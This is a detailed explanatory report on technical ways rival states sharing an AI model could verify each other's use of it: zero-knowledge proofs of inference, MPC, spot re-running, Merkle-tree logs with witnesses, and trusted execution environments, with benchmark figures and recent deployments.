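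A proof can also show that other proofs are valid. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, divides each matrix into small segments, proves each segment, and merges the proofs step by step until only one remains. The final proof is the same size however large the model is. Wang designed the method to scale to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, and built a version of that model to work with the method.

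Liang and colleagues measured how long it takes to prove a model's main operations on 512 tokens. It took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for the largest model, which has 13 billion. Each time is the sum of separate measurements of the operations. The system audits a model on chosen texts, not each answer the model gives to users.

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which can prove that an answer came from Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights. It proves about 110 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100. The only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. FlashProve is faster partly because the model uses only about 17 billion of its weights for any one token, and FlashProve's work depends mainly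 on those. It also proves requests in batches after the model has answered them. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports 111 tokens per second for a batch of 24 requests and 17 for a single request.

| System | Model and hardware | Proving speed | Proof | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT, by Qu and colleagues | GPT-2 on a 32-thread processor | Under 25 s | 101 KB | A single token |
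| DeepProve, by Gailly and colleagues | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | 174 and 86 tokens per minute | Takes 1 to 3.7 s to check | The whole answer |
| *NanoZK* | A small GPT-2 variant on one processor | 94 s | 5.7 KB | One layer of width 128 |
| zkLLMPoT, by Liang and colleagues | A model with 13 billion weights | 131 s | Takes under 0.5 s to check | The main operations on 512 tokens |
| FlashProve, by Anthropic | Llama 4 Maverick on one H100 | 110 tokens per second | 18.78 MB, takes 17 s to check | Up to 1,024 tokens |

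Proving that the agreed model gave an answer still takes far more computing than producing the answer. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* reported that the best zero-knowledge methods were thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. FlashProve uses 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

The consortium could easily handle this workload. If every member used its full quota and every query had the maximum length, one H100 could prove a day's 500 answers in about 80 minutes. The inspectorate would need under two and a half hours to check them and 9.4 gigabytes a day to store the proofs. The commitment to the weights takes 39 minutes to prepare and then covers about 16 million requests, enough for 87 years at that rate.

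The limit of 1,024 tokens is a bigger problem because it covers both the prompt and the answer. Like Bel-0's limit, it rules out long reports and lengthy reasoning.

The inspectorate would also have to trust the software that checks the proofs. Anthropic and its academic partners used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify FlashProve's main security properties. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic and its partners don't promise that the paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code all match. The code is public, so the inspectors can examine this themselves.

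### What Attestable has not disclosed

In its August 2026 launch announcement, the startup Attestable said it had solved the problem of practical zero-knowledge proofs, which it described as "considered impossible". CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI* reports that three mathematicians founded the company in 2025.

noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* compares this announcement with the company's own technical post, which is more cautious and calls the measurements "alpha results". On one H100, the system handles Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion weights, at 53 tokens per second for a single text of 16,000 tokens. For a batch of four texts of 4,000 tokens each, the speed is 77 tokens per second. The proofs take up 4.35 to 7.92 mebibytes, and an ordinary processor checks them in 157 to 648 milliseconds.

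According to the technical post, the system limits texts to 16,000 tokens, one sixteenth of what the model itself accepts, and rounds all matrix multiplications to whole numbers. The post lists both as limitations in one place but calls rounding the only limitation in another.

Attestable doesn't give the total proving time or the memory required. If 53 tokens per second is the speed of the complete proof, which the company doesn't confirm in its post, a 16,000-token text would take about five minutes. The company also doesn't name its proof system or publish the settings and analysis needed to judge how hard it would be to forge a proof. As of 12 August, outsiders had no public software for repeating the tests.

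If the figures hold up, Attestable's system accepts texts about sixteen times as long as FlashProve does, which would suit the consortium better. But A makes the proofs and would gain from any undiscovered way to forge them, so C could hardly accept the proofs until its own cryptographers had studied the method.

### The host still reads the question

A proof of inference can hide C's query from the inspectors but not from A. In *NanoZK*, for example, the provider sees the prompt, as in an ordinary cloud service. The inspectors need only a commitment to the query. If C uses the same commitment for the weapons rule, they can also check that the model answered the query that passed the filter.

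One way to get a proof and still keep the query from A is for several servers to make the proof together under MPC, which cryptographers call a collaborative SNARK. (A SNARK is a short proof that the prover can send in a single message.) No server then needs to know the query. In the sumcheck example, suppose that the servers know the weights 3 and 5 but hold only shares of C's numbers, 2 and 4. The three numbers in the curve *p*(*k*) are

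- 3 · 2 = 6,
- 3 · (4 − 2) + 2 · 2 = 10,
- 2 · (4 − 2) = 4.

Each calculation only adds secret numbers or multiplies them by known ones, so every server can compute its share of the curve without sending any messages. If the weights are also secret, the servers need Beaver triples for the multiplications. The servers reveal only the masked values that belong in the finished proof, which the inspectors check like any other proof.

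Unlike the hidden tags in MPC, which protect the result only if at least one server is honest, this proof protects it even if all the servers collude. They could then read C's query, but they couldn't forge a proof that the agreed model answered it. But the servers have to run both the model and the prover under MPC. The earlier estimates for one long answer from a model with 405 billion weights under MPC ranged from days to months, and the proof would add to this.

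*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* describes a method that needs much less computation. C hides a few test tokens among the tokens of its query and sends everything through MPC or FHE, so the host can't tell them apart. The model runs on all the tokens, but C instructs it to keep the two groups separate so that the test tokens don't affect the answer. C then compares the results for the test tokens with a prepared list of what the agreed model should output. If they don't match, the host has run something else.

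Adding three test tokens to a query of 100 tokens takes very little extra work, and a server guessing their positions would succeed about once in 177,000 attempts. The test is also very sensitive to changes in the model. Running the same model in different batches changed the outputs by at most 10.9 on the paper's scale, while one extra training step changed them by at least 471.

The method is less certain than a proof. A host that leaves out one random token of a 103-token input has a 97% chance of avoiding all three test tokens. A rival might also exploit the fact that the test tokens never interact with C's words. With FHE, A could add a change that takes effect only when the surrounding text mentions harbours, and the test tokens' results would still be normal.

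The members would also need someone they trust to prepare the list, or a proof that the list is correct. The method assumes that the weights are public, and public weights would let A run the model in secret.

### Proving only some of the layers

Lim and Yong reduce the work by proving only part of each computation. They divide Llama 2 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, into 163 pieces. A would first commit to the numbers that pass between every pair of neighbouring pieces. The inspectors would then choose three pieces at random, and A would have to prove those as well as the first and last pieces, which connect the computation to the prompt and the answer. In the test, this took 1,259 seconds on a server with 2 terabytes of memory. The proof was 4.34 mebibytes, and checking it took 46 seconds.

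If A ran a different model throughout, nearly every piece would be wrong, and the sample would expose the switch at once. But if only one of the 161 middle pieces is wrong, the chance of catching it is 3/161, or 1.9%. Checking 20 pieces raises the chance to 12.4%, and reaching 50% requires checking half of them. Repeated cheating is easier to catch. If A falsified one piece in every answer, checking 37 answers would give about a 50% chance of exposing it, and checking 160 would give about a 95% chance.

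*NanoZK* suggests checking the layers where errors matter most. In GPT-2, the half of the layers chosen this way accounted for 65% of the model's sensitivity to errors, compared with 54% for a random half. The verifier has to keep its choice of layers secret, or A could cheat in the others.

The inspectors must also choose the pieces after A has made its commitments. If a hash of the commitments determined the choice, A could make small changes and retry until the sample missed the false piece. On GPT-2, each attempt takes 12.5 milliseconds. A could still refuse to continue after seeing an unfavourable choice, so the agreement should treat a refusal as a failed check.

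In Lim and Yong's system, whoever checks the proof sees the prompt and answer. C could check the proof itself to keep both from the inspectors, though A would still see them. C can also ask for more pieces of the same computation later, up to all of them, and could reserve this for the few answers it plans to act on.

### Running the answer again

The simplest check is to run the agreed model again on some of the queries and compare the results. This requires no proof from A, but the checker needs a copy of the weights, machines that can run the model, and the text of those queries. For the consortium, a second copy of the weights also creates a second place where someone could use the model in secret.

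The inspectorate can send its own test questions instead of reading the members' queries. Qu and colleagues suggest a similar approach for regulators, who would query a service anonymously and demand a proof of the answer. But if A can read the questions, it can honestly answer the ones that look like tests and alter its answers about harbours, so this check works better when A can't read the queries.

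Two machines can also run the same model correctly and give different answers. Computers usually round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gets 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 down each time. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds this to 1,010. On graphics processors, the order depends on the hardware and on how many requests are handled together. The differences are tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then be completely different.

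The inspectors should therefore give their own copy of the model the query and A's answer, and check at each token whether the model's scores support A's choice, rather than compare two separately written answers. If A also commits to its scores, they can compare the two sets of scores directly, allowing for some rounding. The measurements with test tokens suggest that this can work, since even one step of extra training changed the scores over 40 times as much as rounding did. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* recommends accepting differences of up to 15 or 20 on its scale. But the models in these tests had at most 8 billion weights, and a hostile A could look for alterations that stay below the limit.

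The members could remove the differences by using the whole-number version of the model, because whole numbers add up to the same total in any order. They could also force every machine to add in the same order, which makes the model slower. A third option is attestation by secure hardware, which takes much less computing than a proof but requires trusting the chip's maker.

Random checks can miss a single altered answer, but C knows which of its questions are important. A can produce a full proof after giving an answer, so if A signs every answer, C can wait and demand proofs for the ones that matter. If A can't provide one, C has the signed answer as evidence. A would learn from these demands which answers C plans to rely on, so C should also request proofs for some it doesn't need.

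## What does a tamper-evident log prove, and what can be left out of it?

The inspectorate needs a lasting record of queries, answers and proofs. If the record is kept on A's machines, A could delete an ally's forbidden question or add a query in C's name after a dispute. A tamper-evident log lets A store the record while the other members check that nothing in it has changed.

### Chains and trees of hashes

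The simplest such log is a hash chain. Each entry gets a link, which is the hash of the entry together with the previous link. If A alters the third of eight entries, the third link and every later one change. An inspector who has written down the eighth link, a 32-byte string, will notice.

Chains are inefficient for checking a single entry. To prove that one entry belongs to a chain of a million, A has to supply every later entry, half a million on average.

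A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes the proof much shorter. For eight entries, A hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. Let *h*(5) be the hash of entry 5 and *h*(5–6) the hash that covers entries 5 and 6. To prove that entry 5 is in the tree, A sends C three hashes: *h*(6), *h*(7–8) and *h*(1–4). C then does the following:

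1. C hashes entry 5 to get *h*(5).
2. C hashes *h*(5) with *h*(6) to get *h*(5–6).
3. C hashes *h*(5–6) with *h*(7–8) to get *h*(5–8).
4. C hashes *h*(1–4) with *h*(5–8) and compares the result with the root.

To pass this inclusion proof with a false entry, A would have to find two inputs with the same hash. Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a tree with 1,048,576 entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The consortium would take almost six years to fill that tree at 500 queries a day.

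*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, also specifies that the log puts a 0 in front of each entry before hashing it, and a 1 in front of each pair of hashes. Otherwise A could pass off a pair of hashes from inside the tree as an entry.

The root changes whenever A adds an entry, so the members also need a consistency proof, which shows that the new tree still contains the old one. Suppose the log had six entries yesterday and has eight today. A sends *h*(1–4), *h*(5–6) and *h*(7–8). The members check that hashing the first two together gives yesterday's root and that combining all three gives today's. If both match, the two roots depend on the same *h*(1–4) and *h*(5–6), so A can't have changed any of the first six entries. For a million entries, a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes.

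### How browsers use such logs

Certificate Transparency is the main precedent. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank presents a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that a particular key belongs to the bank. Browsers trust hundreds of authorities, and any of them could issue a false certificate that lets an attacker pose as the bank.

Authorities therefore submit their certificates to public logs. Each log returns a signed receipt promising to add the certificate within a fixed time, typically up to 24 hours. The major browsers reject certificates without receipts. Monitors read every new entry and alert website owners to certificates they didn't expect. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) cites Symantec, an authority whose false certificates appeared in the logs.

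These logs expose false certificates but don't prevent them, and the consortium's log would likewise record both forbidden and permitted questions. Its monitors could detect less than certificate monitors can, because queries, unlike certificates, aren't public. C could spot an entry that A had falsely made in C's name, but nobody could tell from a question's commitment that it was about centrifuges.

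### One log, two histories

A could keep two versions of the log, showing the inspectors one without B's forbidden query and showing B the full one. Each version would pass its own consistency proofs, because readers compare a new root only with the roots they have already seen. Laurie and colleagues conclude that users must treat the log as a trusted third party unless something else prevents such a split view.

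Readers can catch a split view by comparing what A has shown them, which engineers call gossip. A signs each root together with the number of entries, and this signed statement is called a tree head. Two tree heads with the same number of entries but different roots prove that A cheated, since A can't deny its own signatures.

Gossip requires a channel that A doesn't control. *Fortress* (Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh, 2026) describes how hard this is for users of a messaging service, whose messages all pass through the server they want to check. The server can show Alice and Bob different histories and alter whatever they send each other. Digital signatures don't help if the users also get each other's keys from the server. In the proposed system, users who replace their keys meet one contact in person, and a majority of their other contacts must confirm the new key. The design assumes everyone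 is online in every round. Five states can instead use their embassies and their own communication lines, and a root is short enough to read out over the telephone.

A more systematic solution is to have witnesses sign each tree head before anyone relies on it. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* specifies how this works. A witness checks the log's signature and a consistency proof from the last tree head it signed. If the number of entries hasn't changed, the root must be the same too. The witness then stores the new tree head and returns a timestamped signature. It needs to remember only the latest tree head and never examines the entries.

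Rival members make good witnesses. B can witness the log without learning anything about C's queries, the work takes very little computing, and each member has its own reasons to catch A cheating. Public witness networks have to create this independence deliberately, whereas the consortium would start with five separate governments. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that custodians around the world hold 15 special log-witnessing devices, but that the whole network depends on a single team's reputation.

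The number of signatures required determines how many accomplices A needs to show members different histories. Suppose A needs three of the five members to sign, itself included. It could show one history to B and C and another to D and E, and collect three signatures for each without any accomplice. If it needs four signatures, three of the other four members must sign each history. Any two such groups share at least two members, so A would need two accomplices willing to sign both. Under this four-signature rule, one broken server wouldn't stop the log, but two members could block it by refusing to sign.

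The software must also count each member only once, however many signatures that member provides. OSV's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a checking program that counted separate entries instead of separate logs, so one compromised log could satisfy a rule that required several. The developers have since fixed the flaw, but the consortium's software could fail in the same way if it counted signatures from four of A's machines as signatures from four members.

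A could also show the inspectors an old tree head and hide everything added since. The witness specification leaves this problem open. The consortium could solve it by requiring a new tree head every hour, even when there are no new entries, and treating a late one as a breach.

### What an entry would contain

An entry for one of C's queries could have five fields:

| Field | Purpose | What the other members can learn |
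|---|---|---|
| Commitment to the query | Prevents C from changing the query later | That someone sent a query |
| Sealed copy, which is an encrypted copy of the query | Lets the agreed key holders read the query in an investigation | Its length, unless C pads it; its content, if the key leaks |
| Time | Shows which day's quota applies and whether A met its deadlines | Bursts of activity and working hours |
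| Credential token | Counts the query against the sender's quota | The total number of queries; the sender's identity, if the sender reuses a token |
| Proof of compliance | Shows that the query passed the agreed checker | That it passed; possibly its length, from the size of the proof |

The sealed copy carries the greatest risk, because every member could store the log for decades in the hope of breaking its encryption. The strongest commitments avoid this risk. C could instead keep the copy out of the log and open the commitment on request. The agreement would then have to treat a refusal, or a claim to have lost the file, as a breach. If the sealed copy goes into the log, the binding problem returns, and C must also prove that the copy contains the committed query. The members must decide separately who may unseal an entry.

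The time field can be approximate, for example if A publishes entries in hourly batches. Each member could also add exactly 100 entries a day, using dummy entries to reach that number. This would hide a burst of questions from the other members, though not from A, which sees which entries come with a query to run.

Another approach is to encrypt the revealing fields so that only the auditor can read them. *Auditing without Leaks Despite Curiosity* (2025) does this for shared computer memory, using random keys known only to the auditors and to those who write the data. The auditors can tell what each reader has read, but other readers can't. In the consortium, the inspectors who audit the log work for C's rivals, so hiding the fields from everyone else would achieve little unless the inspectors had to act together to decrypt them.

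If each entry holds a 10-kilobyte sealed copy and a 50-kilobyte proof, the log would grow by about 30 megabytes a day. Every member could keep the whole log and check its own entries privately. Browsers can't do this with certificate logs, which are much larger. Treitz found that none of the major browsers checks whether a certificate is really in the log, partly because asking would reveal which site the user is visiting.

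### Secret records that others can check

Governments have a similar problem with surveillance. Edward Felten's *Secure protocols for accountable warrant execution*, from Princeton CITP, explains protocols for search warrants that he designed with Joshua Kroll and Dan Boneh in 2014. An investigator can read a record only if a court has published a valid sealed order authorising access to it. If someone later challenges the order, the court can unseal it to show which record it covered. As in private information retrieval, the company that holds the data doesn't necessarily learn which record the investigator took.

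The court could still approve an unjustified search, but doing so would leave evidence. In a comment on the proposal, free-software campaigner Richard Stallman said that such systems may make agencies obey the courts but won't protect a whistleblower whom the state has labelled a criminal. The consortium's log would have the same limit, since it can only help to enforce the rules the members have agreed on.

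*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) proposes a way to prove to the public that secret records comply with a law that is also secret. An agency can't backdate a record, and it remains accountable for deletions. The consortium might want this for its weapons list, because publishing the list would reveal which topics the members consider most dangerous. The members would instead publish a cryptographic commitment to the list and prove compliance with the committed version. In a variant of the scheme, an agency pays a fee that depends on the content of its records, such as a fee for a violation, without revealing that content.

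Frankle and colleagues built and tested the main parts of their system for US courts. When police ask a company for data, they can prove that the email address in the request is the one a judge approved, without revealing the address. The proof is 287 bytes, and anyone can verify it in a few milliseconds. If even the link between the request and a particular order would reveal too much, the police can prove only that the address matches one of 1,000 orders. This proof takes about a third of a second to verify and may take a couple of minutes to produce. C could use such a proof to show that its query matches one of the last 1,000 entries (two days' worth at full quota) without revealing which.

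They also measured the joint statistics, with simulated judges on one 16-core computer. Adding up secret counts from 1,000 judges took under 20 seconds after the twelve circuit servers had received their shares. When all the judges took a full part in the computation, it took nearly eight minutes for 300 judges. Counting how many judges had exceeded a limit was much slower, taking tens of minutes in the larger tests. None of these times would be a problem with five members.

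Whoever prepares the system's keys could forge the 287-byte proofs, as described earlier. Frankle and colleagues therefore suggest that several institutions generate the keys together, which is safe as long as at least one of them is honest and destroys its part. This suits rivals, because C can take part and then needs to trust only itself.

### Queries that never reach the log

If A queries the model without recording the query, the log will still pass every check described so far. This is the central weakness of any log, and each possible remedy covers only some cases.

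A signed receipt lets a member prove that A left its query out of the log. C sends its query with the commitment, and A returns a receipt promising to add the entry by a deadline. If the entry is missing from the next tree head after the deadline, C can show the inspectors the receipt as proof. In Treitz's formal analysis of Certificate Transparency, checking receipts against the log removes the need to assume that the log is honest, but gossip doesn't. Gossip compares tree heads, so it can't detect an entry that is missing from everyone's copy, because the tree heads are all identical.

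If A refuses to give a receipt, the inspectors can't tell whether A ignored the query or C never sent it. C could avoid this dispute by also sending its commitment to the witnesses, who would sign the next tree head only if it included the entry.

Receipts don't help when both sides want to hide a query. If B is A's ally, B can throw its receipt away, and A needs no receipt for its own questions. Frankle and colleagues' approach has the same weakness because it relies partly on police and companies to report each other's omissions. Browsers can require receipts because a false certificate is useless until a browser accepts it. An answer is useful to A as soon as A reads it, so no outsider can reject it first.

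A stronger remedy, suggested by the warrant protocols, is to make a log entry a condition of getting an answer. If the members hold the model's weights as secret shares, their servers can be set to compute only after receiving a signed tree head that includes the query. As described earlier, this computation is slow, and the protection fails if A has a complete copy of the model or enough allies to run it. Secure hardware on A's machines might enforce the same condition faster.

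The log entry has to come before the answer. *Auditing without Leaks Despite Curiosity* counts a read as effective once the reader can work out the value, even if the reader never completes the operation. If the answer came first, B could receive it and disconnect before A logged the query.

The inspectors can also compare the log with the amount of computing A's machines do. Suppose the 500 queries logged in a day should take 1,000 processor-hours, and the inspectors can predict this to within 3%. A could use another 30 processor-hours without arousing suspicion, enough for 15 average queries a day or about 5,500 a year. Short questions would be easier to hide. Dummy entries make the comparison less reliable, because A could run secret queries and let the inspectors attribute the computing to the dummies. Preventing this would require the model to process the dummies too, which wastes computing.

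The comparison also requires meters that A can't tamper with, on every machine that could run the model. If A has copied the weights to another building, the meters in the data centre won't register anything unusual.

### Opening a few entries at random

Queries in the log may still break the weapons rule, since the checker makes mistakes. The inspectors can open a random sample of entries and read them. If they open each entry with probability *p*, and *k* entries contain violations, they find at least one with probability

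1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If the inspectors open 1% of entries, they have a 9.6% chance of catching a member who commits 10 violations and a 63% chance of catching one who commits 100. The table also shows the burden on C if it sends 100 queries a day and obeys the rules.

| Share of entries opened | C's innocent queries opened per day | Chance of catching 1 violation | 10 violations | 100 violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
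| 1% | 1 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 5% | 5 | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 20% | 20 | 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% |

Like spot checks on the model, random inspection will probably miss a single important violation. It also reduces C's privacy considerably, since even at a 1% inspection rate, inspectors from rival states would read 365 of C's questions a year.

Inspectors could instead focus on suspicious entries, such as unusually long queries or those sent at odd times. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) tests a comparable approach for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, but its system doesn't cover ordinary queries. The consortium could use the system if A updated the agreed model on the members' behalf.

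The company doing the training commits to a record of every step and regularly saves the complete state of the training. The auditor chooses steps at random only after the company has committed to all the records, so the company can't prepare for the choice. The auditor then restores the last saved state before each chosen step, repeats the training from there and compares the results with the records. The commitment prevents later changes to the records but doesn't ensure that they are accurate, so the auditor has to repeat the work.

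In one test, Xia and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights for 100 steps and planted two false reports and one skipped step. The auditor drew ten steps to check. The first seven passed, and the eighth exposed a false report that listed the size of a change to the model as zero when it was about 0.085. The audit took about 145 seconds, and the training took 363. The repeated steps match exactly only if the company trains in a mode that took 13 to 50% longer on models of this size.

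The auditor can draw most of its sample from the 15% of steps whose records look most unusual. This shortened the audit by 49% in one setting and 67% in another when the company had secretly changed the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. When the company had skipped steps, the records looked ordinary, and the audit took 38% longer than a purely random one with the same chance of selecting a bad step. A member who knew which queries the inspectors found suspicious could similarly make its forbidden questions look routine.

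The auditor also has to see the training data and the saved states, so the method offers no privacy from the auditor. A successful audit doesn't show how much computing A used, so it can't reveal whether A also secretly trained a second version of the model.

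## How far can secure hardware replace trust in the host?

Bel-0, the public chatbot that runs under FHE, writes about two tokens per second because it never decrypts the question. A trusted execution environment (TEE) decrypts the question and runs the model normally, at nearly normal speed. Only the processor's design keeps A's staff from reading the question while the model runs. C would be relying on a chip it did not make, in a rival's building.

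### How a processor shuts out its operator

On an ordinary server, whoever administers the machine can read everything in its memory. Data centres usually divide each machine into several virtual machines using a program called a hypervisor, which can read the memory of all of them. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes the hardware features that prevent both kinds of access.

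The processor encrypts whatever it sends to the memory chips, using a key that no software can read. A's hypervisor still allocates the memory but can read only ciphertext from it. It can also track which parts of the memory a program uses and when, so some information leaks.

The processor measures the software as it loads, by building a hash chain with one link for each part. For a system with three parts, the measurements would be

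*m*₁ = *h*(0, firmware), *m*₂ = *h*(*m*₁, operating system), *m*₃ = *h*(*m*₂, inference program).

If A deletes one line of the weapons filter from the inference program, *m*₃ changes.

The chip can also prove the measurement to someone far away. Its maker builds a unique secret key into each chip, and the chip uses this key to certify a signing key. The chip then uses the signing key to sign a report, called the attestation, that contains the measurement and the firmware version. C checks the signature and follows the certificates back to the chip's maker.

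Large models also need GPUs, which have their own memory. Nvidia's recent GPUs offer a confidential mode with separate keys and attestations. In this mode, the processor and the GPU encrypt the data they exchange. In the machine that Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, the GPUs also encrypt the data they send one another.

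Early TEEs had little memory and needed specially written programs. Newer ones, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, so the consortium could run much the same software as other AI services. Engineers often call the protected program and its data an enclave.

### Keys that only approved software can get

An attestation achieves nothing unless somebody withholds a secret until they have seen it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper on the design of such services, explains how this would work for a model's weights. A stores the weights in encrypted form, and a separate key server holds the decryption key. When the enclave starts, the following happens:

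1. The enclave creates a new pair of keys and puts the public one in its attestation.
2. The key server checks the attestation and compares the measurement with that of the approved software.
3. If they match, the key server encrypts the weights' key so that only this enclave can open it.
4. The enclave recovers the key and decrypts the weights inside the protected memory.

A's machines carry these messages but can't read them. If A starts a modified program, the key server doesn't release the key, and A has only the encrypted weights. A must therefore not control the key server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping it offline for especially dangerous models and connecting it only when an enclave needs the weights.

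The members still have to know what the approved software does. They can read its source code, but somebody has to compile it, and that party could secretly add something. A reproducible build prevents this because the same source always gives exactly the same file, so each member can compile the code on its own machines and all five can compare the results.

### A sealed question and a sealed answer

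One enclave could apply all three of the consortium's rules to a query from C:

1. C sends the enclave a random number. The enclave returns an attestation that includes this number, which shows that the report is fresh, and a public key.
2. C checks the attestation and encrypts a message that contains its query, one quota token and a new public key for the reply.
3. The enclave decrypts the message and rejects it if a member has already used the token.
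4. It runs the agreed filter on the query.
5. It waits for a tree head, signed by the other members, that includes a commitment to the query.
6. It runs the agreed model, encrypts the answer with C's reply key and erases the query.

A single pass inside the enclave does what otherwise takes several cryptographic tools. The binding problem disappears because the filter and the model read the same text. Nobody needs a separate proof of which model answered, provided the enclave checked the weights against the agreed commitment when it loaded them.

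A can switch the machine off, and if the enclave restarts from an old copy of its data, it would again accept tokens used since that copy was made. The enclave should therefore check tokens against the log, which the other members can see, and not rely on a list of used tokens that A stores for it.

As with encrypted queries, A still sees the timing of each message and, without padding, its length. It can also refuse to pass the messages on.

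### How much slower the model gets

Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, ran models on the same machine with the protection on and off. MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion weights, lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four B200 GPUs and about 3% on eight. With a context of 32,000 tokens, the loss was too small to measure.

Most of the slowdown comes from communication between the processor and the GPU. Sending the GPU one instruction normally takes the processor 3.5 microseconds, but about 16 in confidential mode. In an artificial test where producing a token took 181 instructions, confidential mode made each token take 2.4 times as long when the processor sent the instructions one at a time, but only 4% longer when it recorded them once and sent them as a single batch. Serving software with its standard settings can lose 30 to 40% of its throughput for similar reasons, and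 Asad and Grunseid recovered most of that by changing the software.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports larger losses on a rented cloud machine with an older GPU. It recommends reserving 15 to 25% more capacity as a first estimate. The larger model also reached its limit sooner, at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40.

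| Study | Model | GPUs | Length of text | Effect of the protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen2.5, 72 billion weights | One B200 | Not broken down | Under 1% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | Four B200s | Mostly long answers | About 1.5% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | Eight B200s | Mostly long answers | About 3% less throughput |
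| Wang and colleagues | Mistral, 7 billion weights | One H100 | Not stated | First token 22% later, 15% less throughput |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3, 30 billion weights | One H100 | Not stated | First token 28% later, 17% less throughput |

*EnclaveX* (2026) found that on Nvidia's H200, the performance penalty shrinks as inputs get longer and as the GPU handles more requests together, because the GPU then spends more of its time computing and less exchanging data with the processor.

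Checking attestations adds little delay. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source system for private inference, ran Llama 3 8B on an H100 and measured its own overhead separately from the hardware's. For each request, its own steps added less than 10% to the time the GPU spent running the model. Attestation added a few milliseconds per request, because the system reuses a checked report for a while. At 500 queries a day, the consortium could check a new report for each query.

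Computing on encrypted data is much slower than computing in a TEE. An answer that normally takes a minute would take about 62 seconds in a TEE with a 3% loss, and 70 minutes with Bel-0's slowdown. *OpenPcc* cites another FHE system, THOR, that produces about one token every five seconds. TEEs also handle long reports and follow-up questions, which Bel-0 can't.

None of these measurements shows that the protection works. Asad and Grunseid assume it does and measure its overhead. Wang and colleagues ran their tests without Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the machine.

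### Which companies use it, and what outsiders can check

Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs on Apple's own chips and handles requests that are too demanding for the model on a user's Apple device. Google's Private AI Compute combines AMD's protected virtual machines with Google's AI chips. Meta uses AMD and Nvidia hardware for AI features in WhatsApp. According to *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026), Meta's design is meant to keep even its administrators from reading what users type.

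OpenAI is further behind. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company began a pilot with a small group of business customers on 25 November 2026 and has given no date for general release. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), adds that OpenAI has not announced a price, and compares the pilot with a scheme Anthropic announced in September, in which business customers keep their stored data in their own cloud accounts under their own keys. Anthropic's scheme protects records after a conversation, whereas a TEE protects the query while the model processes it.

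These systems differ a good deal in how much an outsider can verify:

| System | Stage | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | In use | The software images, in a public log, and part of the source code |
| Google Private AI Compute | In use | Neither the source code nor the compiled programs |
| Meta's Private Processing | In use | A published outside audit and a public record of approved machines; rebuilding the software exactly remains difficult |
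| Anthropic's design | White paper | The design only |
| OpenAI Private Inference | Pilot | Attestations, by OpenAI's description |
| Phala and NEAR AI, two smaller providers | In use | Source code and attestations |
| OpenPcc | Research prototype | Source code, reproducible builds and software logs |

Apple's log lets researchers see which software is running, but they can't rebuild that software from source. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) had to reverse-engineer parts of the system from the software on Apple's devices. A consortium would need more than Apple provides, since four governments are unlikely to approve a program they can't compile themselves.

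*OpenPcc* raises a second objection to Apple's design. Apple both runs the service and makes the chips that attest to it, so a user who distrusts Apple gains little from the attestation. *OpenPcc* raises the same objection to Google, although its comparison table lists Google as separating the two roles. Its remedy is to use chips from Intel and Nvidia, which don't run the service.

### Three failures in November 2026

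Several smaller companies already sell private inference in TEEs. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes failures at three of them in a single month, none of which required anyone to break the chip.

The security researcher HD Moore uncovered the first case by sending AI providers prompts that contained fake secrets and watching for anyone who tried to use the secrets. OpenRouter, which distributes requests among AI providers, then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which offers only TEE-based inference. The breached Phala server had been running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. The attacker had also broken into a monitoring system outside the TEE. An open-source developer had previously reported similar problems at Phala.

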